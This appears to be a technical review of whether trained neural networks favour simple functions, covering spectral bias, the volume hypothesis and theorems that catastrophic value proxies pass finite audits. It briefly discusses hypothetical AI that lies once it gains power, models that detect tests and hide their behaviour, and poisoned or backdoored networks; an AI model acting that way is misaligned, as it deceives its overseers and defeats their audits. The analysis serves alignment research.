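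The same researchers measured how long real networks took to cut the error to 5 per cent. The time grew as k^1.94 for networks with one and five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a network with ten hidden layers and residual connections. The theory therefore worked well for these networks, although they were much smaller than it assumes. The researchers left open whether it applies to large practical systems, in which K can change considerably during training.

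The gap in learning time between low-frequency and high-frequency waves widens as the number of input dimensions grows. For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows roughly as k^d for large k. Doubling the frequency makes learning about four times slower for d = 2 and about 1,000 times slower for d = 10.

The rates also depend on where the data lie. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, found that the learning time near an input is inversely proportional to the density of training examples there. They proved a version of this for the circle, and their experiments suggest that it holds in higher dimensions. In one of their experiments, a network fitted most of a fast wave in a dense region before it had properly fitted a slow wave in a sparse one. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural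 Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that a bias towards low frequencies persists even when the data are unevenly spread.

### Yes/no inputs and parity

Sine waves suit yes/no inputs poorly, but parities can replace them, as Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods*. If 1 stands for yes and −1 for no, the parity of a set of inputs is their product, up to sign. Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such products. For example, the function "both" is −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂. The number of inputs in a product is its degree, which corresponds to frequency.

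A function's average sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would change its output if flipped alone. It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that copies one input. Across all Boolean functions of seven inputs, it averages 3.5. The maximum is 7, for the parity of all seven inputs, because flipping any one of them changes the parity.

Parity is therefore the extreme high-frequency target, and networks generalise badly on it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs to a ten-bit parity function. The network's output differed from the true function at almost all frequencies. They argue that a small sample of a parity function contains low-frequency patterns by chance, and that the network fits these first, although they do not carry over to the other inputs. This adds to the earlier result that gradients carry almost no information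 about which parity function produced the data.

However, average sensitivity is a poor guide to rare errors. Suppose a network should copy the first of seven inputs but gets one of the 128 rows of the truth table wrong. Its average sensitivity is about 1.08, compared with 1 for the correct function. A strong bias towards low sensitivity would therefore count heavily against parity but hardly at all against this network, even if its single mistake were catastrophic.

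### Transformers

Transformers seem to have a particularly strong bias towards low sensitivity. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, describe two earlier findings. Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that transformers struggle to learn parity even though they can represent it.

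Haris and colleagues propose a different measure, noise stability, which disturbs all the inputs at once. For yes/no inputs, we redraw each input at random with probability 1 − ρ and average the product of the old and new outputs. The parity of m inputs has a stability of ρ^m. With ρ = 0.9, the stability is 0.9 for a function that copies one input, 0.48 for the parity of seven inputs and about 0.005 for the parity of fifty.

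They used a version of this measure for continuous inputs to bound the high-degree content of four language models: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma. For sequences of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), at most about 2 per cent of each function's weight was at degree 15 or above. In three of the models, only five to ten tokens each had a tenth or more of the total influence on the output, and together they had at least half of it. But every token had some influence. The models are small and old by current standards.

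Noise stability, like average sensitivity, barely distinguishes a nearly correct network from the correct function. With ρ = 0.9, the network that copies the first input but gets one row wrong has a stability of 0.894, compared with 0.9 for the correct function.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on noisy parities. Each label was the parity of a hidden half of the input bits, and in some data sets a fraction of the labels were wrong. The transformers were less affected by the noise but did poorly on long parities, while the fully connected networks kept improving on long parities with more data. For a fixed number of training steps, more data could even make a transformer less accurate. Its accuracy on the training examples also stayed low, so the problem was slow learning, not overfitting.

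These differences may not come from architecture alone. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks, and only the transformers used dropout and weight decay, which discourage overfitting.

### Exceptions to the order

Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, concludes that the principle is a tendency rather than a rule. In networks with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere, high-frequency components fall faster than low-frequency ones for some starting errors. But Zhai compares absolute speeds, and the exponential formula also allows high-frequency errors to fall faster in absolute terms. If λ = 1/k² and the errors at frequencies 1 and 10 start at 0.001 and 1, the error at frequency 10 initially falls ten times as fast, but the error at frequency 1 shrinks 100 times as fast in proportion to its size.

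A more basic exception is that waves need not be the eigenvectors of K. In *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, Wang and Gu (2026) study models that add up fixed functions with adjustable coefficients. Errors at different frequencies generally affect one another in these models. They prove that the lower of two frequencies is learned first under certain conditions, but state that this does not always happen.

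The shape of the data can also weaken the bias. Rahaman and colleagues placed training inputs along a flower-shaped curve in a plane. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned targets that oscillated quickly along the curve. When a curve winds back and forth, a function that varies slowly across the plane can change rapidly along the curve. A target that looks complicated along the curve may therefore be fairly simple for the network.

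Engineers can also remove much of the bias deliberately. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, multiplied each ReLU unit by a function that is zero outside a small window of inputs. When fitting curves of one variable, this cut the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5. With a loss used for solving differential equations, networks of the same design learned high frequencies first. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constants inside its units cannot represent even a simple, low-frequency wave such as cos 3θ on the circle.

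### Narrow failures

The neural tangent kernel also describes how training changes a network away from its data. As long as K stays constant, the function after training is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where f₀ is the function before training and the coefficients aᵢ depend on the errors during training. Training therefore adds one copy of the kernel for each example. In the network that Basri, Jacobs and colleagues analysed, each copy is a wide bump that still has 78 per cent of its full height at 30 degrees from the example and 25 per cent at 90 degrees. To make a needle-thin spike out of such bumps, training would need large coefficients of opposite signs that nearly cancel elsewhere. It produces them only when the errors on the training data contain fast waves. If the data contain no spike, training has no reason to build one.

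Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, trained small networks to find functions that describe correlations in certain physical theories. They supplied each function's value at a single point, its behaviour near zero, and a symmetry relating its values at z and 1 − z. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, including ones with matching spikes at, say, 0.2 and 0.8. The networks instead found smooth functions, which were within a few per cent of the known answers because the correct functions were smooth too.

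This is strong evidence against treating a trained network as a typical function with failures near every input. Yao replied that training removes failures near the data and leaves them elsewhere, but this assumes the failures existed before training. A network with small starting weights begins as a nearly flat function.

Large starting weights can leave spikes in the trained network's function. If the training inputs are 0, 1/200, 2/200 and so on, the wave sin(2π·200z) is zero at every one of them. Adding it to the network's function would not change the loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor adding or removing it. Xu, Zhang and Xiao demonstrated the problem by training the same network twice, once from small starting weights and once from weights 100 times as large. Both versions fitted the training data well. The first also did well between the training points, while the second kept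 many of its original wiggles there.

A smooth function can also be wrong over a wide area. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks on points along a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and both classified the points almost perfectly, but they disagreed over large parts of the rest of the plane. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues found that a deep network filled a gap in its data with a slow wave, although a more direct curve would have seemed more natural. The frequency principle therefore gives little assurance about inputs far from the data. It also doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because small changes to thousands of pixels can add up even if the function varies slowly.

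If the data do contain spikes, training can eventually fit them. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues gave random labels to half the images in an MNIST training set. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. Stopping training early can prevent this damage, but it also keeps the network from learning narrow exceptions that are correct.

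That is a problem if safe behaviour depends on such exceptions, as Yao argues. If λ is proportional to 1/k², an exception that requires waves of frequency 100 takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as a pattern of frequency 1. If examples are also 100 times as sparse around the exception, it takes about a million times as long. A network may then treat a rare dangerous input like the harmless ones around it because training favours smooth functions.

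## Whether training keeps the bias

Random networks favour simple functions, and gradient training fits slowly varying patterns first, but neither fact determines how often training ends at a particular function. Training might work like Guess and Check, a procedure that draws random weights until a network gets every training example right, then keeps that network. If gradient descent produced functions in the same proportions as Guess and Check, trained networks would keep the simplicity bias of random ones.

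This would partly help genericity arguments. In the corrected version of Yao's argument, the probability of a safe network is at most K × η. η is the share of networks fitting the training data that also behave safely elsewhere, and K is the largest factor by which training raises the probability of any set of those networks. If training matched Guess and Check, K would be 1, so a trained network would be safe with probability η and the transfer step would hold. But η would have to be a share of weight settings rather than of functions.

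### Gradient descent as a sampler

Guess and Check samples from a Bayesian posterior, because it starts from the distribution of functions that random weights produce and removes every function that doesn't fit the data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gives one reason to expect training to do something similar. With a constant step size, SGD moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and with suitable settings the distribution of the weights it visits approximates a posterior.

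Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two distributions function by function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to separate even from odd handwritten digits, stopping once it got all 10,000 training images right, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They repeated this a million times from new random weights, counting each of the 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible labellings of the test images as a different function. Guess and Check would never finish on 10,000 images, so they instead drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that approximates wide random networks, conditioned on the same training data.

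The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability in each. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10^(−30). The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the test images wrong on average, and the random samples got 1.61 per cent wrong. Only about one labelling in 10^25 has three errors or fewer, so both methods must be enormously biased towards accurate functions. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for other architectures, for film reviews and for several variants of SGD. The agreement became closer as they raised the number of training images from 1,000 to 20,000.

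They explain this by comparing two regions of weight space for each function: the settings that compute it and the starting points from which training leads to it. If the volume of the first region varies by hundreds of powers of ten from one function to another, the volume of the second probably varies with it, whatever the details of the training method.

The agreement is weaker for rare functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples had 99.96 per cent of the probability under random sampling and 97.70 per cent under training. The share held by all other functions therefore rose from 0.04 per cent to 2.3 per cent, so training made this group more than 50 times as likely, and K is well above 1 even here. This makes little difference to average accuracy, but it could matter a great deal for a failure that occurs in one trained network in a thousand. The Gaussian process is also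 exact only for infinitely wide networks, and we can learn very little from 100 images about what a network does elsewhere.

### Guess and Check on real networks

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because well-generalising solutions fill most of the low-loss part of parameter space. They tested it with actual random sampling instead of an approximation, redrawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network classified its few training images perfectly. These networks had similar test accuracy to SGD-trained ones with a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. The researchers concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that any bias of SGD's own is secondary.

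*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to the starting weights. In the ReLU networks it used, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number scales the outputs but doesn't change the predicted class, so the size of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check. It does have a large effect on SGD. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stalls with the decision boundary still very close to some of the images.

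They tested this on 2,000 small convolutional networks that had to learn to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent and Guess and Check 82.8 per cent. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while Guess and Check stayed about the same. Almost all the networks found by Guess and Check improved when trained further with SGD, even though they already fitted the training images perfectly. So at this size, networks that generalise as well as SGD's take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

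Making the networks wider improved SGD but not Guess and Check, which suggests that SGD itself has a bias. Making them deeper hurt random networks and usually didn't help trained ones, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, because their training sets had at most 32 images. Larger sets were impractical for Guess and Check, because random guesses match 32 two-class labels about once in four billion attempts, and each additional image doubles the number of attempts needed.

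### Larger training sets

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulation techniques from molecular physics that can estimate volumes too small to find by random sampling. They estimated how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. Across the four tasks in the version published in 2026, the most typical networks by volume at low training loss generally had better test performance than those trained by SGD and similar methods. This supports the volume hypothesis and seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

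In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko tried to reconcile the two results by varying the amount of data. They used networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting networks. In runs of up to 645 hours, their algorithm moved through the possible networks, flipping a few weights at a time and tracking accuracy on the training and test images. Each visit to a combination of the two accuracies added a penalty that made a return to that combination less likely. Once the algorithm was visiting all the combinations about equally often, they could calculate from the accumulated penalties how many networks had each one.

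The table gives test accuracy on all ten MNIST digits for networks that fit every training image. The first figure in each cell is the most common accuracy among random networks, and the second is the average for networks trained by gradient descent.

| Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| Deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
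| Wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |

For the base network, the gap shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the typical network that fits the data catches up as the training set grows. On this view, Peleg and Hein found a large gap because they used few images, and Yang and colleagues found none because they used more.

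In theory, more data should help random sampling. If random weights give the correct function with probability p, Guess and Check should try on the order of 1/p different functions before it stops. The number of examples it needs then grows with the logarithm of 1/p and doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. A simple target has a fairly large p, so it needs few examples.

But the amount of data can't explain the whole disagreement. Yang and colleagues' training sets included one of 40 data points and one of 250 images. With a similar number of images, 300, Pakman and colleagues still found random networks 8 to 17 points behind gradient descent. The gap for the deeper network on MNIST also widened, from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600.

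The trend also depends on how one measures it. With 30 MNIST images, the random base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained by gradient descent, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So it is hard to say what would happen with 60,000 images, let alone with a language model's training data. The networks also had only 76,000 to 152,000 weights, and gradient descent may behave differently when weights can take any value.

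Gradient descent can also do worse than random sampling. Some networks trained on modular arithmetic memorise the examples first and generalise only much later, which is called grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass, because the optimiser reaches low loss quickly and gets stuck at a solution that doesn't generalise. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had learned modular arithmetic then had to memorise noisy examples. Those sampled by volume kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of SGD, fell to about 75 per cent.

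### A case with proofs

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a problem simple enough to prove theorems about. The learner has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments the table was five by five and the learner saw 15 sums, so infinitely many tables fitted. The correct table had rank one, meaning that each entry was a number for its row times a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. Such a table has nine free numbers instead of 25. The learner builds its table by multiplying several weight matrices together, sometimes with an activation function in between, much as a network combines its layers.

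As the matrices get wider, Guess and Check eventually does no better than ignoring the data. The proof covers activations with σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh, and a fixed tolerance for fitting the sums. In a very wide random network of this kind, the entries of the table become independent, so the sums the learner has seen contain no information about the rest. For the simplest version, with two matrices and no activation function, earlier work proved that gradient descent from small weights recovers the table. Random sampling is therefore provably worse than gradient descent in at least one setting.

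Depth has the opposite effect. For networks without activation functions, with suitably normalised weights and a rank-one target, the chance that Guess and Check fails shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of matrices. A product of many random matrices is very close to rank one, so random sampling is already strongly biased towards the right sort of table. The same bias would presumably hurt if the correct table had a high rank. Whether typical solutions generalise depends on the target as well as the network, which may be why depth helped here but hurt Peleg and Hein's image classifiers.

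### The volume of a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the "local volume" of individual trained networks. This is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the region around the trained weights where the network's behaviour stays nearly the same. To estimate it, they moved from the trained weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the behaviour changed noticeably.

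Scherlis and Belrose estimate that randomly drawn weights have a one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) chance of giving nearly the same predictions as the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. That is one in a number with 360 million zeros. They count predictions as nearly the same if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is at most 0.01 nats, a very small difference. The true probability is probably higher, because the region of matching weights extends unusually far in a few directions, which account for most of its volume, and random directions nearly always miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling more often in directions where changing the weights has little effect on the predictions, but they don't know how close their estimates are.

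Even so, the estimate for Pythia is a useful comparison for Yao's claim that finding a safe network with a million weights would take about 2^1,000,000 random attempts, or one bit of improbability per weight. The estimate for Pythia is about 39 bits per weight, and ordinary training still produced Pythia. A network can therefore have a tiny volume at random initialisation and still be reachable by training.

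A defender of Yao could reply that the estimate describes only the neighbourhood of one network. Good language models as a group surely fill far more of the space, but that can still be a tiny fraction of it. Random guesses match the labels of 600 images in ten classes with probability 10^(−600). Random networks may do better, but Guess and Check is still impractical at this size, while gradient descent routinely fits such sets. Training follows the loss downhill, so it can reach regions that random sampling would never find. The volume hypothesis applies only to comparisons between solutions with equally low training loss.

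Scherlis and Belrose tested this comparison with "poisoned" networks. They trained one image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, and another with an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. Both reached low loss on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network generalised worse. Its local volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but fell below it at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit, and ended smaller. The difference was visible even on images unrelated to the poison, so Scherlis and Belrose hope such measurements may eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

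They think the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. Gradient descent shrinks errors much faster along steep directions than shallow ones, so the final weights don't spread out within a low-loss region as samples from the posterior would. They find it more plausible that training ends up in each of several separate regions with probability roughly proportional to the region's volume. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) suggests how training might be sensitive to volume. Low-loss paths connect different solutions, but changes in curvature along these paths push SGD back towards the flatter regions near the solutions. This may keep SGD away from settings that overfit, even when the loss doesn't rise on the way to them.

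Training can also favour rare solutions. The standard example is the binary perceptron, whose weights are all 1 or −1. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes dense clusters of solutions that make up a negligible share of the total but that learning algorithms can reach, and that generalise better than typical solutions. According to *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), such solutions attract a large class of algorithms that work by local changes. Here, judging by volume misleads in the opposite direction from Yao's argument, because algorithms find better solutions than the typical one.

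### Forgetting the starting weights

The simplicity bias of random networks depends on the size of their weights, at least for activations such as tanh. If training completely removes the effect of the initial weights' size, a bias measured at one size may be a poor guide to the trained network.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of many sizes. With plain SGD, a small step size and batches of 128 images, every version fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. The range was only four to five points with Adam, AdamW and Muon, three methods that adapt their steps during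 training. With a well-tuned version of SGD, which used larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the range was zero and accuracy was 94.2 per cent.

According to Das and colleagues, the speed at which plain SGD forgets depends on the sum of its squared step sizes, divided by the batch size. For the same number of passes, moving from batches of 16 to batches of 128 cuts this quantity by a factor of 64, because the batches are eight times larger and there are one-eighth as many steps. Making the steps ten times larger raises it by a factor of 100, so the two changes nearly cancel. Consistent with this, the range was 22.8 points with small batches and small steps, and 23.8 points with large batches and larger steps. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes raises the quantity only about 17-fold.

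These results help explain why Chiang and colleagues' version of SGD performed so badly, since it started from large weights and never recovered. They also show that a trained network's bias depends on the whole training recipe, so measurements on random networks can't establish it alone. They don't show that good recipes remove the preference for simple functions, because Das and colleagues measured the influence of the size of the starting weights, and a network could lose that influence while keeping a preference built into its architecture.

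### Data that override the preference

However strong the bias towards simplicity is, it does not prevent a network from learning a complex function. In a 2016 experiment, which Mingard and colleagues recount, Zhang and colleagues gave the images in CIFAR-10 random labels. Networks trained with SGD still reached zero training error, with only moderately more computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so describing a random labelling takes about 166,000 bits. Any function that fits the labels, including those the networks learned, must be at least roughly that complex, given the images.

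Training therefore prefers simple functions only among those that fit the data. With the same architecture and training method, a network generalises well from correct labels but can't generalise at all from random ones. A network's ability to memorise noise therefore doesn't support a genericity argument that networks trained on real data will behave like noise. But the preference for simplicity can't protect a network from errors in its data, because training can fit those too.

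Even modest label noise can make the results of training differ from those of random sampling. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the labels in a version of their MNIST experiment, the trained networks got 13.4 per cent of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8 per cent for the random samples. The functions that both methods found had 99.3 per cent of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3 per cent under training. Training made the remaining functions, taken together, more than 100 times as likely, raising their share from 0.7 per cent to 75.7 per cent. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noise reduces the differences in volume between functions, so other factors have more influence on where training ends.

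### Evidence from language models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Peleg and Hein's networks learned from at most 32 images, and Pakman and colleagues' largest network had 152,000 weights. The largest language model in these tests of volume is Pythia 31M, and a model with a trillion weights would be more than 30,000 times its size. The evidence for larger language models is less direct.

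Some of it comes from compression. Suppose that a model makes errors on some share of m independent training examples, and that a code fixed in advance can describe the model in L bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error on training examples + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

A billion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits. With a billion examples, the square root is about 2.4, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the same model can be compressed to 10 million bits, the square root falls to about 0.06. In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds of this general kind for pretrained language models with nearly a billion weights, by training them in a form that compresses very well. This is good evidence that such models can learn real regularities while being far simpler than their size allows.

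The bounds are much less informative about rare failures. A gap of 0.06 allows errors on 6 per cent of inputs. A sharper bound applies when a model makes no training errors, but guaranteeing fewer than one error in a million for a 10-million-bit model would still take about seven trillion independent examples.

Micah Goldblum and colleagues found in 2023 that pretrained language models tend to generate sequences of low complexity, and that models with random weights do too. This matches the results on random networks and suggests that training preserves at least the direction of the bias. However, a complicated function can produce simple sequences. A model could respond to nearly every prompt with simple text and still follow very complicated rules about which text to produce.

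Goldblum and colleagues' work also encouraged the idea that one architecture could have a bias general enough for almost any real task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) by altering transformers to suit particular tasks. They replaced the fixed nonlinear functions inside a transformer with adjustable curves, fitted the curves to one task using held-out data, froze them, and trained new models from scratch. On English text and code, the altered transformers were only slightly better than standard ones, and the improvements mostly carried over between language datasets. On tasks such as addition and nested arithmetic, the altered transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones, and on some tasks differences between random seeds largely disappeared. But a design that suited one of these tasks often did worse than a standard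 transformer on another.

The bias of standard transformers therefore seems to fit language fairly well and exact procedures rather badly. Copying a sequence of symbols has one of the shortest descriptions of any task, but a standard transformer that learned to copy sequences of up to ten symbols failed completely on much longer ones. So a transformer won't necessarily learn a rule that is simple to state, including a rule about safe behaviour, from examples that fit it.

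## Theorems that a dangerous function exists

Some arguments for unavoidable failure rely on constructing a function that passes a given safety test, however strict, and is still catastrophic. These arguments don't depend on how many functions fail. The constructions are mostly sound, but they don't give the probability that training will produce such a function.

### One wrong state

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train a powerful agent, check its values against human values and then let it optimise the world. A human value function f gives each possible state of the world a number from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best), and the agent has its own value function g. The researchers can't make g exactly equal to f, but they can require the two to be similar in some specified way. The paper calls any g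 that meets this requirement a proxy for f.

An optimiser turns the function g into a probability distribution over states, which concentrates on the states where g is highest as the optimiser's power k grows. For example, one optimiser multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × g) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every initial distribution, the expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit.

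In the finite version, f and g may differ on at most a fraction β of the states. The example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two approaching trains.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

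The agent is right about three of the four states. If all four start equally likely, the optimiser described above gives the crash a probability of 31 per cent at k = 1, 70 per cent at k = 10 and 99.995 per cent at k = 100.

Cross and colleagues prove that if f is not constant and no state has a human value of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β allows even one wrong state. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so a catastrophic function would still meet a requirement that allowed one error in a million.

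The result is milder if people consider some states perfect. If f takes at least three values, a catastrophic g must then be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. But this is partly because the definition of catastrophic is strict. If an agent gives one terrible state the same top value as the perfect ones, its value function is not catastrophic, because some optimisers would pick a perfect state, even though others would pick the terrible one.

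### A spike at the worst state

In the continuous version, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and f and g are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1. When the researchers sample a state at random, the probability that f and g differ by more than α must be below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every f, however small α and β are. They construct it from f in four steps:

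1. Find a state b that people consider the worst, so that f(b) = 0.
2. Trim the extremes of f by at most α/2, so that no state has a value of 0 or 1.
3. Add a spike that rises to 1 at b, and another somewhere else that falls to 0, so that the function still covers the full range.
4. Narrow the spikes until a random sample lands in them with probability below β.

The worst state is now the only one with a value of 1, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser ends up arbitrarily close to it.

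Gradient training seldom builds a thin spike unless the data contain one, and Cross and colleagues describe their construction as "not particularly natural". But in a space with many dimensions, a spike can fill a tiny fraction of the space without being very thin. In ten dimensions, a ball with a radius one tenth of a cube's width fills about one part in four billion of the cube.

The theorem holds only because the requirement limits how often f and g differ substantially, but not how far apart they can be. If they differed by at most α at every state, the state where g is highest would have a human value within 2α of the best. But random sampling can't establish such a bound, and the experiment by Berner and colleagues showed how much larger a network's worst error can be than its average error.

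### Finite tests

Yao proves a similar theorem about audits in *The Alignment Trap*. Given any finite list of test inputs and another input x* that is not on it, a policy that is safe everywhere except at x* passes every test but causes a catastrophe at x*. Most networks can represent such a policy, and for yes/no inputs a single extra ReLU unit can create the exception. Großmann cites a related result by Agarwal (2026) that finitely many observations cannot generally certify alignment over an unbounded range of inputs.

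In Yao's proof, the policy is chosen after the audit is known. In practice, developers can train a network first and draw the test inputs at random afterwards. A network that fails on 1 per cent of inputs then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests, but the same tests would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs on one input in a million.

The theorem also applies only to audits that check outputs. An auditor who can read the weights can sometimes prove that a network is safe on every input, as in the earlier example where small weights kept the output below 0.4.

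In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a similar argument about what language models learn. A model might learn to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. All data from before that date fit both functions. The date has passed, but any later one would work as well. Infinitely many misaligned functions therefore fit any set of test results. Arvan concludes that reliable alignment is impossible and that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

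The conclusion about probability doesn't follow, because the number of misaligned functions that fit the data doesn't determine their total probability. Suppose we give the truthful function a probability of 99 per cent and divide the remaining 1 per cent among the possible dates of betrayal, with half of it for the first date, a quarter for the second and so on. Infinitely many misaligned functions still fit the data, but their total probability is 1 per cent. We could just as consistently give them a total of 99 per cent.

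The argument would also undermine nearly all other predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that the emeralds examined so far fit "all emeralds are green" no better than they fit "emeralds are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise." Arvan recommends controlling AI the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices. But infinitely many hypotheses on which those practices stop working tomorrow also fit the evidence.

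Arvan's separate concern is that language models can detect tests and hide what they would otherwise do. This could make hidden misalignment more likely, but it is a claim about what training produces and needs its own evidence.

### Does a simplicity prior supply the probability?

Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. To calculate that likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over proxies. They consider a simplicity prior, which gives a function f a probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. But they note that the answer would depend on the choice of universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), which amounts to a choice of programming language.

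The invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c for every f.

The proof uses an interpreter for language A written in language B. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in A gives a program in B with the same output, so K_B(f) is at most K_A(f) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

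The constant c is the same for every function, so it hardly matters for objects with complexities of billions of bits. But a simplicity prior puts complexity in an exponent, so if c is 1,000 bits, switching languages can change a function's weight by a factor of up to 2^1,000, or about 10^301.

We can therefore design the programming language to give almost any answer. Let g be a catastrophic function with a finite table of values, and let A be an ordinary language. In language B, the program "0" outputs g, while "1" followed by a program in A runs that program. In B, g has a complexity of one bit and at least half of the total probability.

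In language C, "0" followed by a program in A runs that program but suppresses the output if it is g. Only one particular 1,000-bit string produces g, so g has weight 2^(−1,000). In both new languages, every function other than g needs a program at most one bit longer than in A.

The choice of language matters especially for catastrophic proxies, because they may be only slightly more complex than f. Specifying an arbitrary state out of a million takes about 20 bits, but a program can pick out "the state that f ranks lowest" with a fixed number of bits, however many states there are. Changing f so that its worst state counts as the best adds only a constant number of bits to its complexity, and that number depends on the language.

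One reply is that a network's architecture fixes the language. The weights are the program and the network is the interpreter. Language B would correspond to a network with g already built in, which engineers have no reason to build. The experiments with random weights measured the relevant probabilities directly, at least for small networks, and found that the probable functions were also simple by ordinary measures. This exception may also be hard for a network to compute. A short program can find the worst state by checking every state in turn, but that can take far more steps than a network has layers.

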